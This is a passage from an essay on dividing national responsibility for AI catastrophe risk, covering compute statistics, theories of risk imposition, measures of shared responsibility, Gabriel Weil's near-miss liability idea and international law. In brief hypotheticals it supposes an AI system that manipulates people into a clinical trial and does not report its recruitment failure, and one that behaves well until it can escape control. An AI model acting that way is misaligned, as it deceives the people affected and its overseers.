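| Performance of known GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Compute, by where the chips ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Newly acquired compute | first half of 2026 | 78% | – | – | 何 |
| Compute, by home country of the owner | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | – | Epoch AI |
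| Notable new models, by developer's country | 2025 | 53% | 32% | South Korea 5% | Stanford HAI |
| Training compute of notable models | to August 2026 | nearly all, together with China | nearly all, together with the United States | very little | Poleg |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | 2025 | very little | very little | Taiwan: almost all | Stanford HAI |
| Exports of AI-related goods | 2025 | – | 18% | Taiwan 12%, Hong Kong 11% | Insurance Business |

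China's share ranges from about 5% to 32% in this table, whereas counting by consumption instead of production barely changes its share of historical carbon emissions. Taiwan's share is almost zero on some measures and nearly 100% on another. Shares vary this much because the rows count different things, such as models, chips and dollars of exports, which can't be converted into one another. Carbon accounting methods all divide up the same tonnes and differ only in which countries they assign them to.

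Real cases can involve several countries. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the American lead in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. If one of those models helped someone build a weapon, the United States would have supplied the hardware, China the model, and perhaps a third country the user.

### No known rate converts compute into danger

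Suppose governments agreed to count compute by the developer's country and somehow obtained perfect data. They would still need to get from compute to risk:

country's share of the risk = (its compute × its danger per unit of compute) ÷ (the same product, added up over all countries)

A tonne of carbon causes the same warming whichever country emits it, so a country's share of emissions is also its share of the warming. Compute cannot be used this way because the danger per unit varies from country to country, and nobody has measured it for any of them.

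Two countries with the same amount of compute can create very different amounts of risk. In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B each have compute equal to a million H100s. Companies in A use 90% of it to recommend videos, detect bank fraud and run old models, and the other 10% to train a model well behind the frontier. In B, one company uses nearly all of it to train and run a frontier model, which it releases after a week of tests. Suppose that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 from A's activity and 1 in 1,000 from B's. B then creates about 99% of the two countries' combined risk with half of their compute.

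Now B's company buys another million chips and uses them only to test and monitor its model, which halves the risk from B. B's share of the compute rises from a half to two-thirds, so a treaty that charged by compute would charge B more even though its risk had fallen. Meanwhile, a laboratory in A discovers how to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. A can now build what B built using the chips it already had, but its share of the compute does not reflect this.

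All the differences between A and B have counterparts in the real world. First, most AI compute does not go to frontier developers. Epoch estimates, more tentatively than usual, that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, robotics, biology and uses such as recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. In mid-2025, recommender systems used about half of Meta's compute. All these other uses may do harm, but few people expect them to cause a catastrophe.

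A country's total compute might become a better guide to its frontier work than it is today if frontier developers come to hold a much larger share of the world's compute. Epoch gives a naive illustration, not a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

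Compute is also only loosely linked to capability, because better algorithms and data let developers do more with the same chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. The match may not hold on other benchmarks, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. But it is hard to see how any fixed rate for converting compute into capability could cover both models.

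American and Chinese models are closer in capability than the two countries' compute would suggest. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's, but the lead of American models at only six to nine months. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it takes around 20 months to grow sevenfold. If American compute grew at the same pace, China now has about as much as the United States had 20 months ago, yet its models are much less than 20 months behind. Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, perhaps through more efficient training, rented chips or learning from American models.

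Investment is an even worse measure of a country's part in AI risk. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, while the best American model scored only 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The 2.7% gap may understate the American lead. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan describes a clear American lead across many benchmarks, including those for long tasks that a model carries out by itself. The ability to do such tasks probably matters more for loss of control than a good average score.

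Two equally capable models can also be dangerous in different ways. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while Chinese companies are racing for wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes. The American strategy seems more likely to produce a system that nobody can control, and the Chinese strategy to give a useful tool to somebody who wants to do harm. Adding these dangers together would require estimating how likely each is, and experts disagree widely about that.

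Governments could negotiate a rate. They already convert methane into a carbon dioxide equivalent, at a rate that depends on how many years of warming they choose to count. For AI, they might count only the compute used for frontier models, which would exclude the video recommendations in country A. They might also reduce a country's share if it had good safeguards. But the physics of methane limits what negotiators can plausibly propose. Nothing similar limits them on AI, so each government could hold out for the formula that made its own share look small.

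### Countries with little compute

Countries with little compute could matter more than they seem to if compute is a poor guide to danger. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) object that AI governance research focuses almost entirely on the United States, China and Europe. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help determine whether highly capable AI leads to a catastrophe.

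Part of their case is that a company could train its models far from its customers, because only a system that is answering users must exchange data with them constantly. Countries with cheap land and governments eager for investment might attract the data centres, and those governments' rules would then matter. India had also built 18 supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world in 2023.

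Abungu and colleagues also point to labour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Companies hire many of these raters in poorer countries. A third route is fine-tuning, which here means training a freely available model a little further. This could happen almost anywhere. Finally, they argue that developing countries have shaped treaties on climate and drug patents and could do the same for AI.

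Some of this is now out of date. State supercomputers now look unimportant. Epoch notes that even Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, have only a marginal role in AI clusters. The scale of training has also grown. Abungu and colleagues used an estimate that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts to train the most capable models, and argued that many sites in the global south met that standard. OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 190 times that minimum.

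They were right, however, that huge data centres might appear outside the usual countries. Epoch's 2025 list includes a planned 1-gigawatt site at Jamnagar in India, owned by Reliance Industries, with an estimated 450,000 Nvidia chips. The Gulf states have larger plans, some of which involve American companies as operators or tenants. But for now the United States is acquiring a growing share of the world's new compute, so hosting gives other countries less influence than these plans suggest.

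The argument about fine-tuning has become stronger, because freely available models such as DeepSeek's are now not far behind the best. Fine-tuning needs so little compute that it would add almost nothing to any national total. Human labelling is probably less important than it was in 2023, because developers now rely partly on feedback from other models and on tasks that software can check. There are no good national figures for labelling work. It would be odd to count it towards a country's share of the risk in any case, since developers use human ratings partly to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

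Abungu and colleagues write mainly about influence, which differs from contribution. If India could stop a dangerous training run at Jamnagar, that would be a good reason to want its cooperation, but it would not make India responsible for the danger before any such run took place. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Taiwan. TSMC's chips have gone into nearly every frontier model, so Taiwan has contributed causally, but its power to stop the supply is a much stronger reason to involve it than its share of the blame. Nobody could replace TSMC quickly, whereas if one coal exporter stopped selling, its customers could buy most of their coal elsewhere.

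### How much of a ranking is possible

We can calculate how much the danger per unit of compute would have to differ between countries to change their ranking, even without knowing what that danger is. According to Epoch's import data, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. China would therefore contribute more to the risk only if each unit of its compute were more than seven times as dangerous as a unit of US compute.

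The United States more likely than not contributes the most to AI catastrophe risk, though nobody should be very confident about this. American developers reach each new level of capability first, and they use far more compute at the frontier. But China gets nearly the same capability from much less compute, and its companies give away more of their models.

The gap between these two countries and the rest is much more certain. All other countries together have about 18% of the compute, and their developers train almost none of the largest models. A country with 1% of the compute would have to create 72 times as much risk per unit of compute as the United States to match its total, or 10 times as much as China to match China's. A small country could reach such a rate if someone there fine-tuned a dangerous model, but no one could know in advance which country that would be.

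Premise (2) therefore holds for AI only in a weak form. The evidence supports ranking the United States and China well above all other countries, and probably the United States above China. But it does not justify assigning them 72% and 10% of the responsibility, and it gives hardly any basis for ranking Norway against Kenya.

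## Responsibility for harm that has not happened

Climate change has already damaged crops, homes and coastlines, so countries that accept a share of responsibility for warming are answering for harm that has occurred. No AI catastrophe has happened, and perhaps none ever will. A government whose companies build frontier models could argue that it has no damage to repair and owes no compensation for an accident that has not happened.

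Most people think a drunk driver does something wrong even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone. But philosophers disagree about why this is wrong, and the answer affects whether anyone can demand payment or only that the driver stop.

### Is a risk already a harm?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines a man who throws a log into the highway while clearing his land, not caring where it lands. A walker comes along later, sees the log and doesn't trip. Thomson thinks the man acted wrongly but did the walker no harm. She thinks the same of someone who plays Russian roulette on a person who never finds out, if the chamber is empty. People would often rather have a bruise than a small chance of death, but in Thomson's view that preference does not make the chance of death an injury.

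*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) argues that risk is itself a harm, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks and are worse off when someone imposes them. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that imposing a risk on people reduces their freedom. If someone sets a trap on a path, everyone who might have used the path has one fewer safe option, even if nobody ever steps in the trap. The risk of an AI catastrophe would be worse in this respect, because it would leave people no safe alternative.

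Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, rejects both arguments. In one case, Beth fires a revolver at Adam, reasonably believing that one of its six chambers holds a live bullet, when in fact she has loaded a blank. The risk existed only in Beth's mind, so it can't have damaged Adam's interests. In another, a lottery machine will fire a real gun at Adam if ball 13 comes up. Suppose a guardian of Adam's interests learns from a perfect predictor that a different ball will come up. The guardian would pay nothing to remove the risk, which suggests that the risk alone does not harm Adam.

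Rowe is probably right about these cases, but they are "pure" risks, meaning that the harm never comes and the potential victim knows nothing about the danger. AI risk is not pure in this sense, because people know about it. Some governments pay for safety institutes or for protecting hospitals and power grids from attacks that use AI, and they bear these costs whether or not a catastrophe happens. Rowe accepts that knowing about a risk can cause separate harms, such as fear, and the cost of precautions seems to be another. A country that spends money guarding against other countries' models has therefore suffered a loss, even if risk is not itself a harm.

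The law mostly holds people liable only for harm that has happened. Tort law is the part of the law under which people sue each other for wrongs other than broken contracts. Finkelstein wrote, "In tort, there can be no damages if no one has been harmed" (quoted in Adar and Perry's *Negligence Without Harm*, 2023). *Unrealized Torts* (2002) defends this position, arguing that negligence law imposes duties not to injure people but no separate duty to avoid creating risks. The philosopher David McCarthy suggests instead that the underlying rule is to hold people liable for the risks they impose. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his theory against the objection that it conflicts with how negligence law works.

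This dispute is mainly about compensation, but most of what countries might owe for AI is prevention. Thomson's man with the log should keep his logs off the road even if nobody has tripped, and he should bear the cost of putting them somewhere else. The argument from contribution therefore requires only that imposing this particular risk on other countries is wrong unless something justifies it. It doesn't require that a catastrophe occur, or even that risk itself be a harm.

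### What could justify the risk

Some risks need little justification. Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that somebody who makes toast has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, yet no neighbour has a right to stop them. But people's right against risk may not be limited to high risks. It is clearly wrong to pick a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and fire it at a sleeping person, even though the chance of death is 1 in 600,000 if each revolver has six chambers.

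A threshold also gives odd results when many people share a risk. If a factory owner dumps poison into a river and exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of harm each, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is nearly two in three. A rule based only on each person's risk might treat this as more acceptable than a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming a single neighbour. In an AI catastrophe, by contrast, the victims would be harmed together. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, each person would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, however many people shared the risk. A threshold would therefore have to be quite high to exempt frontier developers.

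McCarthy sets no threshold and holds that every risk imposed on others infringes their rights. Strong enough reasons can make the infringement permissible, as when someone takes another person's medicine without asking because they would otherwise die. Smith objects that this gives rights very little weight if a wish for toast can outweigh a neighbour's right not to be exposed to the risk of a toaster fire. Smith instead separates how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A gun that fires during Russian roulette has worked normally, while a toaster that burns down the house next door has malfunctioned badly. For AI, the question would be whether a catastrophe would require an extraordinary failure or could result from developers' ordinary work.

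Consent is the easiest justification to understand, but hardly anyone has given it. People who accept a chatbot's terms of service agree to use a product, not to let its maker endanger the world, and people who have never used a chatbot have not accepted even those terms. A government might consent for its citizens by signing a treaty, but there is no treaty in which governments accept the risk of a catastrophe from frontier models.

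Shared benefit is a stronger defence. Risk analysts usually compare everyone's total gains with everyone's total risks, and frontier AI might well pass that test if it cures diseases and makes people richer. In medical trials, however, ethics committees often ask whether each patient's expected benefit justifies that patient's risk. AI is less likely to pass this second test for people in countries where few use it, unless new medicines and cheaper goods reach them too.

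The strength of a complaint about risk also depends on reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another, but all of them get to drive, so the exchange is roughly fair. The United States and China endanger each other by running frontier models, which weakens any complaint either government might make against the other. Kenya and Norway impose no comparable risk in return, so their complaint is stronger.

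*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines the idea, held by some philosophers, that compensation can help justify a risky but useful activity. For example, a mining company may be entitled to endanger nearby houses if it will repair any that it cracks. But *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to risk harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. An AI catastrophe would be one of the clearest examples of such harm. A promise to compensate the survivors would justify very little, so countries that rely on compensation to justify the risk would have to provide some before any catastrophe, such as money for other countries' defences.

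Thomson's explanation of the log case offers the leading states a limited defence. One log in a road adds little risk, but the risk would grow dramatically if the law let everyone dump debris there, so the man's act was wrong largely because a law forbade it. If the town had set aside that stretch of road for dumping, he would have done nothing wrong. No international rule forbids training a frontier model, so a government could argue that its companies are doing nothing wrong either. This defence works only for small risks, because imposing a large one, as in Russian roulette, is wrong even if no law forbids it.

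### How risks combine

Many developers contribute to the risk at once, so it is hard to say how much of it each is responsible for. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist call this the problem of many hands and think it has grown partly because people's actions now often produce risks instead of direct harm. When the risks are small and independent, the arithmetic is easy. Suppose one developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years and two others have a 1% chance each. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented.) The chance that all three avoid causing one is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96.05%, so the joint risk is about 3.95%.

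A developer's marginal contribution is the joint risk with its activity minus the joint risk without it. Without the riskiest developer, the joint risk would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%, so that developer contributes 1.96 percentage points. The other two contribute 0.97 points each. The three contributions total 3.90 points, almost the whole joint risk, so dividing responsibility 2:1:1 instead would change each developer's share very little.

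With larger risks, the contributions no longer sum to the total risk. If two developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 75%. Removing either one lowers it to 50%, so each contributes 25 percentage points, and together they account for 50 of the 75. The other 25 points are the chance that both would cause a catastrophe, in which case removing only one would prevent nothing.

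Shapley shares divide up the whole amount. Each developer's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the developers could have started. Here, the first to start adds 50 points and the second adds 25, so each developer's share is 37.5 points.

If two developers would each certainly cause the same disaster, neither makes a difference to whether it happens, because the other would have caused it anyway. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it would be absurd to conclude from it that nobody is responsible.

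A milder version of this may be common in AI, because developers train their models in similar ways. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used training method has a hidden flaw that would lead any developer using it to cause a catastrophe. If two developers use the method, their joint risk is 10%, and stopping only one of them would not reduce it.

Racing has the opposite effect, making developers' contributions add up to more than the total risk. Two developers might each create a 1% risk if they worked alone, but a joint risk of 6% if competition made both skip tests. Stopping either one would then cut the risk from 6% to 1%, or by 5 percentage points, so their contributions would add up to 10 points.

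Shapley shares also depend on whether the risk is divided among companies or countries. Suppose that two American companies and one Chinese company all use the flawed method. The American share is two-thirds if the risk is divided among the companies, but half if it is divided between the countries, because either country alone would produce the full 10%. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either division. Carbon accounts avoid this problem because tonnes of emissions can be added together.

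### Responsibility as raised probability

Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, propose a measure of responsibility under which contributors do not excuse one another. They first describe a problem with asking whether an outcome would have happened anyway. If five people push a car off a cliff and three would have been enough, no single person made the difference. One familiar solution counts a person as a cause if they were a necessary part of some sufficient group, such as any three of the five. But this only sorts people into causes and non-causes. Hiller and Heitzig want degrees of responsibility, so they treat a choice as a cause to the extent that it raises the probability of the bad outcome.

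Their method starts with a tree of chance events and everyone's possible decisions. To score a choice, they fix a scenario, meaning what everyone else does and how any unknowns without agreed probabilities turn out. They then calculate how much the choice raised the lowest probability of disaster that the person could still achieve. They repeat this for every scenario, take the largest increase as the risk the person took with that choice, and add up these risks over all the person's choices.

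People can't lower their scores by guessing what others will do. A soldier in a firing squad may be almost sure that the others will shoot, but Hiller and Heitzig think this should not reduce the soldier's responsibility for shooting.

They tested the measure on a simplified climate decision with two actors. One is the United States and the European Union combined, and the other is China. Each chooses between keeping emissions at 2017 levels until 2040 and cutting them to an equal share per person of the remaining carbon budget. The bad outcome is warming of at least 1.5°C. An actor that cuts its emissions scores zero. If neither does, the United States and the European Union together score 50% and China scores 66%. The scores leave out emissions before 2018. They also add up to more than 100%, so they can't be used directly as shares of the costs.

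The table shows, in percentage points, the results of applying their measure and the others to the invented AI examples. For their measure, each developer's only choice is whether to develop.

| Developers | Joint risk | Marginal contributions | Shapley shares | Hiller and Heitzig's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2%, 1% and 1% | 3.95 | 1.96, 0.97, 0.97 | 1.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 2, 1, 1 |
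| Two independent risks of 50% | 75 | 25 each | 37.5 each | 50 each |
| Two that would certainly cause the same disaster | 100 | 0 each | 50 each | 100 each |
| Two with the same 10% chance of a hidden flaw | 10 | 0 each | 5 each | 10 each |
| Two that race (1% each alone) | 6 | 5 each | 3 each | 5 each |

Marginal contributions are useful for deciding whether stopping one developer would help. Shapley shares are suited to dividing a bill, because they always add up to the joint risk. Hiller and Heitzig's measure is better for judging how carefully a developer should behave, given that it can't rely on others to behave badly.

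Under this measure, a government also can't avoid responsibility by arguing that nothing has happened yet. In one example, somebody sees a stranger drowning, hesitates, luckily gets a second chance and saves them. Hiller and Heitzig still assign some responsibility for the hesitation, because the rescuer had no control over whether a second chance would come. A developer that releases a poorly tested model would likewise be responsible for the risk it took, even if nobody ever misuses the model.

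Their approach is hard to apply when nobody knows whether acting or holding back is more dangerous. In one of their examples, people must decide whether to warm a world that may or may not be heading into an ice age. In such a case, under any measure of this kind, either people are responsible whatever they do or nobody is responsible. A state that believes its lead in AI protects everyone could claim to be in this position.

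### What remains when a country stops

If the United States stopped emitting carbon dioxide tomorrow, its past emissions would keep warming the planet. But much of the risk from its frontier models is a flow, which lasts only as long as the country trains and runs them. A system that nobody is running can't escape human control, and software that a power grid's operators have removed can't make the grid fail.

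The risk a country created last year is gone once the world has survived it. Somebody who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour and hits an empty chamber may deserve punishment, but that shot no longer endangers the neighbour. Adding up each country's AI risk since 2012, say, as researchers add up emissions since 1850, would therefore be a strange way to decide who should pay for prevention now, though the total might still be relevant to blame.

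Other parts of the risk do accumulate. Other people may still have copies of a model. Chips that a country has exported keep working after it leaves the industry, but newer chips soon outclass them, so their contribution to the risk fades sooner, as methane's warming effect does compared with carbon dioxide's. Published methods last much longer because nobody can withdraw the knowledge. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and it is the design behind most of today's language models.

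The passing of time does not in itself weaken responsibility for adding to a danger that builds up. Hiller and Heitzig compare adding to such a danger to planting a bomb with a 50-year timer, though they allow that responsibility shrinks if the danger fades, as it does when a pollutant decays. Thomson describes two people who pour poison into a lake on different days. Neither pours enough to kill the fish without the other, but the first person's poison makes the second's lethal, and Thomson thinks each of them caused the deaths. A laboratory that publishes a method may similarly help another laboratory build a dangerous model.

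In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Their release plausibly helped other developers catch up with the leaders, which could push the leaders to release new products too hastily. If one of those products then did harm, nobody could plausibly sue Meta, even though its release had increased the risk.

It would be even harder to hold countries responsible for published methods. If Google's researchers had never published the transformer, somebody else would probably have found something similar within a few years, so publication mainly made the method available sooner. Methods are also useful for medicine and for making AI safer, and research teams often include people from several countries. A small part of AI risk does accumulate and last, as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere, but nobody keeps accounts of it, and it is not clear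 that anyone could. A country's responsibility depends mostly on what it is doing now, so it can reduce that responsibility quickly.

### What developers knew

Early emitters could say they didn't know about the harm, but frontier AI developers have acknowledged the danger in writing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI. The governments of the United States and China had notice too, since both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm.

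Developers and governments can reply that they knew catastrophe was possible but not how likely it was, since experts still disagree widely about the probability. This reply is partly right, because a person who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 has much less reason to stop than one who thinks it is 1 in 10, and no experiment can settle who is right. One common account, described in Placani and Broadhead's *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, defines probability by how often something happens in a long series of similar cases, but there is no such series for a catastrophe that has never happened.

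But responsibility does not usually require a precise number. Ekeli, writing about risks to future generations, requires only that people be able to foresee that an action can harm resources needed to live. A review of Oberdiek's book on Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, describes a more demanding standard, under which people should judge a risk as a reasonable person would and have a duty to take reasonable care to find out the relevant facts before they act. Disagreement among experts therefore gives developers a reason to investigate further, and developers are best placed to do so because they have the models.

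Thomson is stricter still. She thinks what people ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not they could have known them. Even the person with the rigged light switch would infringe the victims' rights, though they would not be at fault. On this view, a country might wrong others by allowing a dangerous model even if all the evidence indicated it was safe. That seems too harsh a standard for blame, but the leading states are responsible for AI even under a milder one.

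Disagreement about the overall probability of catastrophe also affects countries' shares less than it affects the total. If the risks are small, and an optimist and a pessimist disagree only about how dangerous frontier models are in general, their estimates for every country differ by the same factor. They can therefore agree about each country's share, as scientists can for warming. If they also disagree about whether freely available models are more dangerous than closely guarded ones, their estimates of the shares will differ too.

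### Charging for near misses

Polluters usually pay after the damage, but after an AI catastrophe compensation might be impossible. Human extinction would leave no one to sue or be sued, and a smaller disaster could still destroy the courts. Even if the courts survived, a company that had killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families. Weil points out that such a company has no financial reason to care whether it might kill one million people or ten million.

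In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says liability insurance coverage tends to be capped at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at around $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, so $10 billion would cover roughly a thousand deaths.

Weil's solution is to make companies pay extra when a smaller accident reveals that they were risking a much larger one. Suppose a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial, and the system struggles to find volunteers. Instead of reporting this, it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The victims could sue for their injuries, but the case also shows that the company was using a system that would deceive people to reach its goals. Under Weil's proposal, the court would add punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, to reflect the catastrophe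 that such a system might have caused.

In the interview's example of such a case, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000, counting only people now alive. At $10 million per life, the total is $81 billion, nearly all of it for the extinction risk. Courts would divide this sum among the near misses they expected such systems to cause. A company that expected to pay it would have a reason to delay a risky model, even if no regulator knew how to make the model safe.

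Experts would disagree in court about the probabilities, as they do elsewhere. Weil thinks this is tolerable as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. The accident also provides evidence about what the developer should have known. But American courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size, so the proposal would require a big change in the law.

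The scheme also depends on near misses being common. If there are a thousand for every catastrophe, the company responsible for each one can pay a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost and stay solvent. With insurance of 10 billion dollars per case, a thousand near misses would cover 10 trillion dollars, or a million deaths, while ten would cover only 10,000 deaths. Covering extinction would take about eight million near misses, so the scheme can't fully charge for the worst outcome unless companies can pay far more per case. A system clever enough to behave well until it could escape human control might also give no warning.

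Weil wrote the proposal for companies, and it would be harder to apply to countries. Governments are generally immune from lawsuits, and Weil expects officials to respond more to politics than to the threat of damages. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's court judgments, so that a developer could not avoid paying by keeping its assets abroad. Such treaties would help victims in Kenya recover money from an American or Chinese company, but they would not hold either state responsible.

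Countries could go further and agree to pay into a common fund after near misses on their territory, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. That would give each government a reason to hide near misses when other countries most need to hear about them. A regular charge on frontier development would avoid that problem because countries would pay it whether or not anything went wrong. But governments would have to agree on how much risk each country's developers create, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

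## When a company's work counts as its country's

Charging each country for the risk its developers create would mean treating OpenAI's work as American and DeepSeek's as Chinese. Under international law, however, a state is normally responsible only for what it did or failed to do itself, not for what a private company does. The United States would therefore not be responsible for a model that a private firm trained in California merely because the firm is American.

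The standard guide to when a state is responsible for conduct is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers who codify international law for the United Nations. Governments had not turned the articles into a treaty as of the United Nations' status page *State responsibility* (2015), but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under the articles, a state acts wrongfully if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The state must then stop the conduct and make full reparation for any injury it caused.

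A state can be morally at fault without breaking any legal rule. But lawyers have long decided when a government should be held responsible for what private people did, and the argument from contribution depends on the answer to that question.

### Companies that act for the state

If an army unit or a government ministry trained a frontier model, the state would be responsible for it as for any other official act, even if the staff had exceeded their orders. A state is also responsible for a private firm when the firm uses governmental powers given to it by law, as a contractor running a prison does. Training a model to sell to the public is not a governmental power.

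State ownership is not usually enough either. State-owned enterprises are separate legal persons, so in principle their home state is not responsible for their conduct (Baetens 2021). The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* likewise treats the exceptions as rare. If owning a developer does not make a state responsible for its conduct, giving it cheap electricity or a tax break does not either.

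A state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The commentary on this rule, reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross, discusses how much control is necessary, using a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had paid, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American conduct, because nobody had shown that the United States directed the operations in which the abuses occurred.

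A defence ministry that ordered a model for cyberattacks and supervised its training might meet this test. A government that merely urged its companies to win an AI race would not, even if the urging led them to skip safety tests. The government would have helped cause the danger, but the companies' conduct would still not count as the country's.

Finally, a state can adopt private conduct as its own afterwards. Iran did this after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Politicians' frequent boasts about their country's AI companies fall well short of adopting those companies' conduct.

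### A state's own failure to take care

A claim based on due diligence avoids the problem of attributing the company's conduct to the state, because the claimant only needs to show that the state failed to supervise the company with reasonable care. That failure is the state's own conduct, since regulators and ministries are state organs and a failure to act counts as conduct under the Commission's articles.

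The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) records the classic arbitration, which concerned a Canadian company whose smelter in British Columbia sent sulphurous fumes over farms and forests in the United States. The tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause such injury by fumes in another, if the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It awarded the United States $78,000 and limited the smelter's future emissions. The case is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because Canada had agreed in 1935 to submit the dispute to arbitration and everyone knew where the fumes came from.

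The International Court of Justice applied the duty in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two foreign-owned mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and one of them, owned by the Finnish company Botnia, began operating. Argentina sued Uruguay, not Finland, because Uruguay had licensed the mill and could control it. The Court found that Uruguay should have cooperated with Argentina and their joint river commission while the mills were still being planned. It did not find that authorising the Botnia mill broke Uruguay's duty to protect the river, and it awarded no compensation. The Court said that due diligence means making suitable rules, enforcing them and monitoring private operators.

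McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, notes that the Court linked the duty to notify a neighbour with due diligence. But according to *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, the judgment left unclear whether a state that skips a procedural step has also failed to prevent harm. The Court set out the steps more plainly in a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A state must find out whether a project could do significant harm across the border, assess its environmental impact if so, and consult the neighbour if the assessment confirms the risk. Costa Rica had built a road along the border without a proper assessment, and the Court ruled against it on that point even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

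Due diligence suits private AI development better than the other routes because governments don't train most frontier models but can regulate the companies that do. It also excuses states for accidents that no reasonable regulator would have prevented. The International Law Commission states in its commentary that responsibility under the articles results only from a wrongful act. A careful state would therefore owe nothing under them, however much its companies had added to the risk.

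A government that sued after an AI catastrophe would have to prove several things:

- **The duty covers this kind of harm.** Most of the cases are about pollution. A claimant could cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which Albania had to pay for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The International Court of Justice relied there on a general duty not to let one's territory be used knowingly against other states' rights.
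- **The state had power over the activity.** This is easy if the company trains its models at home and harder if it works through foreign offices and rented chips.
- **The state knew of the danger, or should have known.** The United States and China would struggle to deny this after signing the Bletchley Declaration.
- **The state failed to take reasonable measures that were open to it.** There is no agreed standard to measure it against. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, describes voluntary frameworks in Singapore, non-binding guidelines in India, a bill still before Brazil's legislature, and an American framework that looks forward to future federal legislation.
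- **The failure caused the loss.** A claimant seeking compensation would need evidence that a missing test, for example, would have found the flaw and that the regulator would then have stopped the release.

It would also need a court. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so either could usually refuse to appear unless a particular treaty gave the Court authority.

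Timing is another difficulty, because under the Commission's articles a state does not breach a duty to prevent an event until the event occurs. Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is such a duty, but before a catastrophe the safer claim would be that a state had failed to assess the danger or to consult the countries at risk. If a state owes the duty to the whole international community, any other state may demand compliance, even if it has not been injured. Kenya could then complain about lax supervision of frontier models in the United States or China without waiting for a disaster.

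### Does the law already require states to regulate AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states have a duty to act now, based on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. By the same reasoning, expert disagreement about AI would not justify waiting.

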